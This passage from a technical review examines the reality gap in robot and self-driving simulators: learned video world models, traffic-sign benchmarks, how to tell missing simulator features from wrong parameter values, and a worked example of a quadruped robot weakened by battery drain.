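The detector also made too many false reports of cars, arguably because training had included no buses or trucks as negative examples. A content gap can therefore include both wrong values and missing kinds of object. Fitting can correct the spacing if simulated cars are too close together, but someone has to add the missing buses.

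### Signs that a car has to obey

An object in the catalogue may still have no effect on what a policy should do. Prakash and colleagues used 100 road signs as scenery, which was enough for training a car detector, but a driving policy has to obey signs. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) reports that most simulators for testing driving decisions have no explicit traffic rules, and that simulators built from recorded drives often leave out most signs.

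The researchers added 34 signs to an existing simulator, each with a program that detects violations, and built scenes in which the sign affects how the car should drive. In some, the shortest route to the destination is forbidden and a longer one is legal. They then measured how often a planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path, reached its destination without disobeying the sign. Standard planners did so in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases. One of them, PlanT-2, improved from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent after the researchers gave it the signs as inputs and trained it on 36,828 examples of driving that obeyed them.

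The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, so their low scores are not surprising. The extended PlanT-2 also records which sign is in force, because a speed limit still applies after the car passes the sign. These additions made the network only 0.4 per cent larger.

Smirnova and colleagues changed the inputs and the training examples together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. They also tested only in simulation. The planner received the signs directly instead of detecting them in camera images, and it had trained on the same 34 signs, though on different roads.

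Like a sign, an ambulance needs rules and a reward as well as a detailed model. Adding only the model to the catalogue may be worse than leaving ambulances out. A policy trained without ambulances might slow down for an unfamiliar vehicle, but a policy trained with only the model would have been trained to keep driving with an ambulance behind it.

### Simulators that learn from video

Building objects and rules by hand is slow, and several companies now train simulators on video instead. Such a simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that takes recent camera images and the car's action and generates the images that follow. If ambulances appear in the recordings, the network can learn what they look like and how they move without anyone adding them to a catalogue.

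*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the driving company Wayve trained on about 25 million two-second clips, or almost 14,000 hours of video, from the UK, the US and Germany. A first network compresses video into a short numerical code. To generate new video, the model starts with random noise in place of the code, removes the noise in 50 small steps, and turns the result back into images for up to five cameras. At each step it uses the user's instructions about the car's speed and steering, the weather, the type of road, and the position and size of nearby vehicles.

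Waymo (2026) built its simulator on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo says this lets it simulate events its own cars have never recorded. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The simulator produces lidar data as well as camera images.

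*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a model based on Cosmos, NVIDIA's general video model, and trained further on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. The developers say it can generate storms, snow and unusual objects, such as a mattress on top of a car. Like Waymo's elephant, these examples show that a simulator can contain things its engineers have not modelled individually.

### How engineers request a rare event

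Waymo's engineers can change the weather or produce an entire scene, including the elephant, by describing it in words. They can also arrange a scene by placing other road users, choosing how they behave, and setting the road layout and traffic lights. Or they can replay a recorded drive and change the car's actions, to see what might have happened if it had not yielded.

GAIA-2 accepts similar requests. Russell and colleagues gave it a few frames of real video and then steered the car towards oncoming traffic. In the generated video, an oncoming car swerved out of the way. They also used boxes to specify the paths of other vehicles, creating cars that brake suddenly or speed through an intersection.

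Text prompts have a narrower role in OmniDreams. A prompt changes the weather, the lighting or the time of day "without modifying the underlying scene geometry". A separate program, AlpaSim, tracks where everything is and draws a simple picture of lane lines and boxes. OmniDreams turns this picture into realistic camera images, the policy responds with an action, and AlpaSim updates the car's position. Other road users follow paths supplied in advance, for example from a recorded drive. If a prompt made one of the boxes look like an ambulance, the cars around it would still follow the paths they took when no ambulance was there.

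Specifying the car's own movement can also change other parts of the generated scene. When Russell and colleagues asked GAIA-2 for a car starting from rest, without giving it any earlier video, the result included a British traffic light changing from red and amber to green. Cars in the recordings often start moving when a light changes, so a moving car makes a green light more likely in the generated video. On a real street, the light does not depend on the car, and a test of whether a policy stops at red must keep the light red whatever the policy does.

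GAIA-2 lets the user set the traffic lights, which should prevent the problem for them, but it may still arise with anything the user has not set. For example, if the recorded drivers nearly always pulled over for ambulances, a policy that drives on could make an ambulance less likely to appear, so the simulation would be less likely to reveal that the policy fails to pull over.

### Whether the generated traffic behaves correctly

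Most published tests of these simulators assess the images. Russell and colleagues measured how realistic the video looked, how consistently things moved, and whether vehicles appeared inside the requested boxes. None of these measurements shows whether a real driver would have swerved as the generated one did. Waymo's description of its simulator gives no accuracy figures. It appeared three months before the company's recall over flooded roads. The recall does not show that the simulator was at fault, because it is unclear whether Waymo had used generated floods to test its cars at higher speeds.

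Wayve has since replaced GAIA-2 with GAIA-3. The trade publication EVMagz reports that the new model is roughly twice the size and was trained on about ten times as much data. Wayve says that simulated tests in early studies closely matched real driving results, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, another trade publication. Such a match would be better evidence than realistic images, but so far the claim comes only from Wayve.

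NVIDIA compared four driving policies on 501 scenes, using both OmniDreams and a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The policies ranked in the same order in both. But three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras, which may have made the order easy to reproduce. The test changed only the source of the images, not the traffic or physics. It supports using OmniDreams images to compare policies, but does not show whether other road users react as they should.

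Independent results are less encouraging. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that no driving world model did well on every measure. Those with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics, while those with stable geometry fell short on behaviour. The benchmark came out before Waymo and NVIDIA described their models, so the newest simulators may do better. A later benchmark, *VehDyn* (2026), criticises existing tests for mainly assessing whether motion looks plausible and where vehicles go. Few compare generated motion with controlled measurements of how a vehicle responds.

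Models that generate only vehicle paths, not images, give some idea of how hard behaviour is to learn. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of about 8 per cent for its simulated traffic, compared with 24 per cent for the next best method, but real drivers collide far less often. The evaluation also measured overall similarity to recorded driving, so a model could score well without learning how drivers respond to an ambulance.

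These weaknesses matter more if a company trains and tests its cars in the same learned simulator. In a Stanford University policy brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well, because the test contains the same error. They conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging world models in safety-critical use.

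Correct behaviour would still leave the reward to be specified. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey, define a world model as a system that estimates

p(s′, o′, r | s, a)

This is the probability of the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and the action a. A video generator supplies o′ but not r. Even if its images show other cars moving aside for an ambulance, the policy can learn to pull over only from a reward that someone has defined or from recordings of drivers who pulled over.

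### What the data and prompts supply

A learned simulator can show things that nobody listed, but how often depends on its recordings. Suppose a certain vehicle appears in one of every million clips. A collection of 25 million clips would contain about 25 examples, which might be enough to learn roughly what the vehicle looks like. If the simulator reproduces the frequencies in its data, an engineer who generates 10,000 scenes without asking for this vehicle has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. Asking for it by name is far quicker, but the engineer must think of it first, as with the ambulance parameter p.

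Developers can also make rare events more common in the simulator. For OmniDreams, they searched their recordings for conditions that were too rare, including unusual weather, construction zones and complicated interactions between road users, and gave these clips more weight in training. However, developers must again decide what to search for.

General video collections, such as the one behind Genie 3, widen the range of objects considerably but are less likely to show how those objects respond to a driverless car. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary video is abundant, while recordings that pair actions with their results are much harder to obtain. A model can learn from wildlife films how an elephant looks and walks, but general video contains few examples of an elephant reacting to a robotaxi that stops, honks or tries to drive around it.

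## Telling a missing feature from a wrong parameter value

Adding an object or a variable to a simulator takes far more work than changing a number, so engineers need to know which one a failure calls for. The failure alone seldom tells them. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The event "records an outcome, not its cause", because the robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late.

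### How specialists sort the causes

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Within dynamics, they separate modelling, parameterization and unmodelled effects. Modelling covers simplifications such as treating bodies as perfectly rigid or leaving out the battery. Parameterization covers values that are hard to measure, such as mass and friction. Unmodelled effects include wear and heat.

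According to the survey, system identification "may be ineffective" when a simulator rests on fundamentally inaccurate assumptions, such as treating a flexible body as rigid. The survey suggests residual models for such cases. Yet a note in its margin says that domain randomization "can reduce all kinds of reality gaps". This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the survey classifies gaps by the part of the robot system they occur in. Randomization can affect several of these parts by varying masses, camera noise and delays, but this doesn't add anything that is missing from a part.

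*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, shares its main title with the survey by Gao and Gautam's group but distinguishes the two problems more clearly. It divides errors in simulated dynamics into wrong parameters and missing mechanisms, and notes that no parameter value can repair a model that omits the twisting of a cable or the softness of a gripper pad. It also describes a distribution gap, in which training does not cover the objects and tasks that the robot meets, and an objective gap, in which success in simulation does not guarantee success in reality. For example, a simulator may reward a robot for pushing a part to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. A driving simulator without ambulances has both gaps, because the policy never practises with an ambulance and is rewarded for driving on.

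Neither classification has a separate group for hidden variables. If we sort the survey's main causes by the four kinds of error instead, most of them can fall under more than one, depending on the simulator and the task:

| Cause in the survey | Usual kind of error | When it is a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Wrong value | Missing mechanism, if friction changes with sliding speed and the simulator's formula ignores this |
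| Rigid bodies | Missing mechanism, if a part bends only while it carries a load | Missing hidden variable, if the part keeps vibrating or stays bent afterwards |
| Battery charge | Missing hidden variable | Wrong value, if the charge hardly changes during the task |
| Motor temperature | Missing hidden variable | Wrong value, if the motors stay at a steady temperature |
| Wear | Missing hidden variable over months of use | Wrong value within a single day |
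| Delay | Wrong value, if the simulator stores earlier commands | Missing hidden variable, if it does not |
| Human behaviour | Missing kind of situation, if no simulated person behaves that way | Wrong value, if simulated people do so too rarely or too slowly |
| Object detail | Missing kind of object, if the simulator leaves out a hole or a step | Wrong value, if the hole or step has the wrong size |

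Several of these labels depend on how fast a quantity changes. The Shanghai monograph similarly advises redrawing each randomized parameter as often as the real quantity varies. An object's mass stays the same for a whole episode, sensor noise changes with every reading, and a motor's response drifts slowly with temperature and wear.

Virtual walls, another cause in the survey, are easier to classify. These are software limits, common on real robots, that stop an arm from entering a forbidden area. A simulator without them lacks a mechanism rather than a state feature, because it already tracks the arm's position. Air turbulence, which the survey also lists, doesn't fit any of the four kinds well. It is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions grow until even an accurate simulator predicts the wrong motion.

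### Studies that count failures

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists a symptom for most causes, such as overshooting for wrong parameters or drifting performance for wear, but it does not count how many failures each cause produces. Symptoms also overlap. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) lists slipping both as a sign of wrong dynamics or timing and as a sign of wrong contact physics. It also warns that two walking policies with similar scores in simulation may fall at different rates on hardware.

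Several studies classify failures by what an observer can see. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists the cause of every failure on a two-armed robot. One of its models failed in 23 of 30 trials. In 10 of those, it ran out of its 25 rounds of action. It knocked the object over in 4 and reasoned for too long in another 4. The remaining five were unsafe poses, incomplete lifts and one wrong object. A robot might knock an object over because the simulated arm had the wrong delay or because the simulator lacked some property of the object, and the count does not distinguish between these causes.

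*ROBOGATE* (2026) tested seven robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, after moving them from one simulator to another. Six of the seven failed mainly by missing the object they were trying to grasp. The two simulators differed in images, contact physics, object shapes and layouts, so the test cannot show which of these differences caused the misses.

*SIMPACT* (2025) divides failures into perception, planning and execution, and reports that planning failures were the most frequent. Its execution failures are actions that worked in simulation but failed on the robot because of differences in geometry or dynamics. Wrong parameter values or missing mechanisms could explain these differences. None of the three studies reports what share of failures came from missing features, so their counts don't show whether missing features or wrong values are more common.

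### A test in five steps

An engineer with one failing robot can often learn more than these counts show. The test below needs a record of the commands sent to the robot, its movements, the outcome, and conditions such as battery voltage, temperature and floor type.

1. Rebuild the failed attempt in the simulator and run the same policy. If the policy fails there too, the simulator can already represent the problem, and better training may be enough.
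2. If the policy succeeds in the simulator, search for a parameter setting that reproduces the real record. Check the setting on recordings that played no part in the search. If it works on those as well, a wrong value can explain the failure.
3. If no setting works, compare the leftover error with the simulator's own variables and with quantities outside its state. An error that depends only on simulated variables, such as speed, suggests a missing mechanism. An error that also changes with battery voltage suggests a missing hidden variable.
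4. Look for two real cases that have the same simulator state but need different actions. If there are any, the simulator lacks a feature that matters for the task. This step applies even if the simulator predicts every movement correctly.
5. Add the suspected feature and retrain. Compare the result with a policy that had the same amount of training and tuning without it.

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) automated a version of the first step for a robot that tidies tables and shelves. The robot uses a learned model to predict how each action will change the relations between objects, such as which object is inside which box. When the real outcome differs from the prediction, the program rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the action. The program attributes the failure to an error in the learned model if the simulated outcome matches the real one, and to a gap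 between simulation and reality if it doesn't.

Their results show why this step should come first. In a simulated table-tidying task, one model succeeded in 11 per cent of trials. Another 2,000 general training examples raised this only to 16 per cent, but 20 examples resembling an observed failure raised it to 86 per cent. The simulator could already produce these useful examples, but someone who saw only the failures, and perhaps the small gain from the 2,000 extra examples, might have concluded that it lacked something.

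The method rebuilds each object as a simple shape with preset friction, and Huang and colleagues warn that leaving out an important feature of an object can make the method mislabel a failure. They also assume that nothing on the robot has broken and nobody has disturbed the scene.

In the second step, it helps to restart the simulator often from a recorded state and compare short stretches of movement. The Shanghai monograph explains that an early mistake takes a robot into unfamiliar states, where its next actions are worse. The visible failure may therefore come long after its cause. Short stretches make it easier to find when the simulator's movement starts to differ from the robot's.

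The fourth step requires individual cases, because overall scores can completely hide a missing feature. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a common measure of simulator quality, the correlation between several policies' scores in simulation and their scores in reality. Suppose that ten driving policies differ in how smoothly they drive, but all of them ignore ambulances. In the earlier numerical example, ignoring ambulances lowered the average reward from 1 in the simulator to −1.02 on the street. If each of the ten policies scores the same 2.02 lower in reality, the correlation is 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, even though it has no ambulances.

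### A leg that weakens as the battery drains

An invented example shows how the five steps would work. A four-legged robot can get past a low wall by walking around it or jumping over it. The jump takes 16 newton metres of torque from its knee motors. The simulator doesn't model the battery, but it has a parameter for maximum knee torque, which the engineers have set to 20 newton metres. The real robot clears the wall all morning but falls in the afternoon.

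The engineers rebuild the afternoon's jumps in the simulator, where the robot clears the wall every time. The simulator is therefore wrong about something. They then record the knee pushing as hard as it can at four levels of charge:

| Battery charge | Measured torque (N·m) | Torque in the fitted simulator (N·m) | Leftover error (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 17 | +3 |
| Two thirds | 18 | 17 | +1 |
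| One third | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| Almost empty | 14 | 17 | −3 |

The best single value is 17, which still leaves errors of up to 3. If the sensor is accurate to 0.3, those errors are too large to be noise. The engineers could fit each recording perfectly on its own, but only by using 20 for the first and 14 for the last. If a parameter needs a new value every hour, it is taking the place of a variable missing from the model.

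The error is the same at every knee angle and speed tested, which is evidence against a missing mechanism that depends on either. The error does change with battery voltage, but the motors have also been warming up all day, so it would also track their temperature. To separate the two, the engineers test the robot with a full battery and hot motors and measure 19.5 newton metres. With an almost empty battery and cool motors, they measure 14.5. The battery therefore accounts for 5.5 of the 6 newton metres lost, and heat for only 0.5. Without this check, they might have added temperature to the simulator and left out the battery.

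Whether the battery matters depends on the task. Suppose a successful jump scores 1, a fall scores −10 and walking around the wall scores 0. If the maximum torque falls steadily from 20 to 14 newton metres over one charge, the robot is strong enough to jump for the first two thirds of it. Always jumping then scores 2/3 − 10/3 = −2.67 on average, while jumping only when the voltage is high enough scores 0.67. The battery matters here because the best action in the same simulator state depends on the charge. If the wall were lower and jumping it required only 12 newton metres, jumping would be right at any charge, and the engineers could safely leave the battery out.

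For the last step, they train three policies without memory. The first, trained with the torque limit fixed at the fitted value of 17, learns to jump every time and earns −2.67 on the real robot. The second, trained with limits drawn at random between 14 and 20, learns to always walk around because jumping is too risky, and earns 0. The third, trained in a simulator that includes the voltage and given the voltage as an input, earns 0.67. Randomization prevents the falls here, but the robot needs the added variable to jump only when it is safe.

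A policy with memory might do no better than the second policy. Ordinary walking might need only 8 newton metres, which the motors can deliver at any charge, so the robot's recent steps would not reveal a weak battery. To detect one, the policy would have to learn to push hard against the ground before each jump and measure the resulting force. If it learned to do this, it could earn almost as much reward as the policy that receives the voltage.

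### Ways the test can mislead

A parameter setting can reproduce the record without showing which value was wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where the resistance may come from a heavier block, higher friction or both. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 takes 3.9 newtons to push at constant speed, and so does a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2. Accelerating the block at 1 m/s² distinguishes the two cases, because the lighter block then takes 4.9 newtons and the heavier one 5.9. The Shanghai monograph recommends planning such experiments, with quick reversals to test the motors, controlled pushes to test friction and loaded lifts to test inertia.

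A model may fit its data well and still lack a state feature, as in the earlier example in which engineers recorded only a cold motor. The monograph advises testing at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data, which can expose such an omission. But these tests would not reveal the effect of a draining battery unless testers also varied its charge.

*Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) takes a more favourable view of such fits, arguing that a few adjusted simulator parameters can often absorb the effects of whatever the simulator omits, even if their values differ from direct measurements. The argument borrows from renormalization in physics, in which a theory uses adjusted values for quantities such as an electron's mass to account for effects it does not describe in detail. Research that Aljalbout and colleagues review gives the argument some support. In one study,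 choosing simulated parameters for the resulting controller's performance worked better than using the most likely estimates.

This advice is sensible for many missing mechanisms, but it cannot help when the same state calls for two different actions. Adjusting a torque limit, for example, would not let the robot determine when to jump. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* itself recommends that researchers first identify which physical details the simulator omits.

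The third step has a similar weakness, since the engineers can compare the error only with conditions they recorded. An unrecorded variable will look like noise, though the order of the trials may reveal it. If a robot succeeds six times and then fails four times, chance is an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 210 possible orders of six successes and four failures puts all the successes first. Something probably changed during the trials, but the order cannot show whether it was the battery, the temperature or the light in the room.

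If a feature had no effect during the recordings, leaving it out of the simulator causes no error against them. For example, recordings of ordinary walking would not show that the battery limits a jump. According to the monograph, a simulator fitted to one policy's behaviour can remain wrong in situations that this policy never enters. Finding no error therefore supports the simulator only under the recorded conditions.

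If the last step succeeds, it shows that the added feature was enough, but another repair might also have worked. For the overheating Go2, a penalty on torque would probably have kept the motors below their limit without simulating their temperature.

### The cases sorted by kind of error

Labeling an error as a missing feature or a wrong parameter value is most certain in simulated experiments, because the researchers introduced the error themselves. For example, Rizvi and Tomar's two pendulums differ only in two parameters, mass and rod length. On real robots, the label is fairly certain if the researchers changed one thing and the failure disappeared. In the driving cases, the labels describe errors in the cars' software, not in a simulator.

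The number of cases of each kind is weak evidence of how common that kind is, because researchers tend to publish extensions that worked, and companies report only failures serious enough for a recall.

| Case | Kind of error | How firm the label is |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with the wrong mass and length | Wrong values | Certain, because the researchers set them |
| Simulated hopping robot with a light torso | Wrong value, held fixed | Certain, for the same reason |
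| Industrial arm without joint friction | Wrong values | Firm: fitting cut the joint error from about 7 degrees to under 2 |
| Puck-pushing arm trained with a fixed delay | Wrong value | Fairly firm: varying the delay helped greatly, but there were few trials |
| Overheating Go2 | Missing hidden variable (motor temperature) | Firm on the cause, though based on single runs; a torque penalty might also have worked |
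| Balloon robot BALLU | Missing mechanism (air resistance) | Fairly firm: the learned force doubled the forward distance, but the number of trials is unknown |
| Humanoid on sand | Missing mechanism (sinking) | Moderate: the comparison took place in a more detailed simulator |
| G1 humanoid's ankles | Missing mechanism (a linkage) | Moderate: the real robot had no comparison with fitted parameters |
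| ANYmal's motors in 2019 | Missing hidden variables, wrong values or both | Weak: fitting alone worked on an ANYmal in 2025 |
| Robot hand without simulated backlash and delays | Missing mechanisms | Fairly firm: the median fell from 13 targets to 2, over ten runs each |
| Block caught in the hand's screw holes | Missing object detail | Weak: the researchers saw it happen but did not add the holes and retest |
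| A1 on sand and foam | Missing mechanism that training covered | Firm that the simulator lacked it; the reason for the success is untested |
| Uber crash in Tempe | Missing goal for jaywalkers, discarded positions and wrong braking settings | Firm that all three were present; unclear which repairs were necessary |
| Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian | Wrong estimate of the impact's direction, or no record of a missing person | Disputed between Exponent and Koopman |
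| Waymo car hitting a pole | Probably a wrong value (the damage score), with a missing map entry | Moderate: the recall report does not explain the low score |
| Waymo cars hitting chains and gates | Unknown | The recall report gives no cause |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | Lost detection of the lights, or conflicting rules | Weak: the recall report is too brief |
| Waymo cars on flooded roads | Missing hidden variable (water depth), wrong value or both | Weak: the recall report fits either |
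| Waymo cars in construction zones | Unrecognized zone, wrong weighting of hazards or both | Open: Waymo's own report names both |
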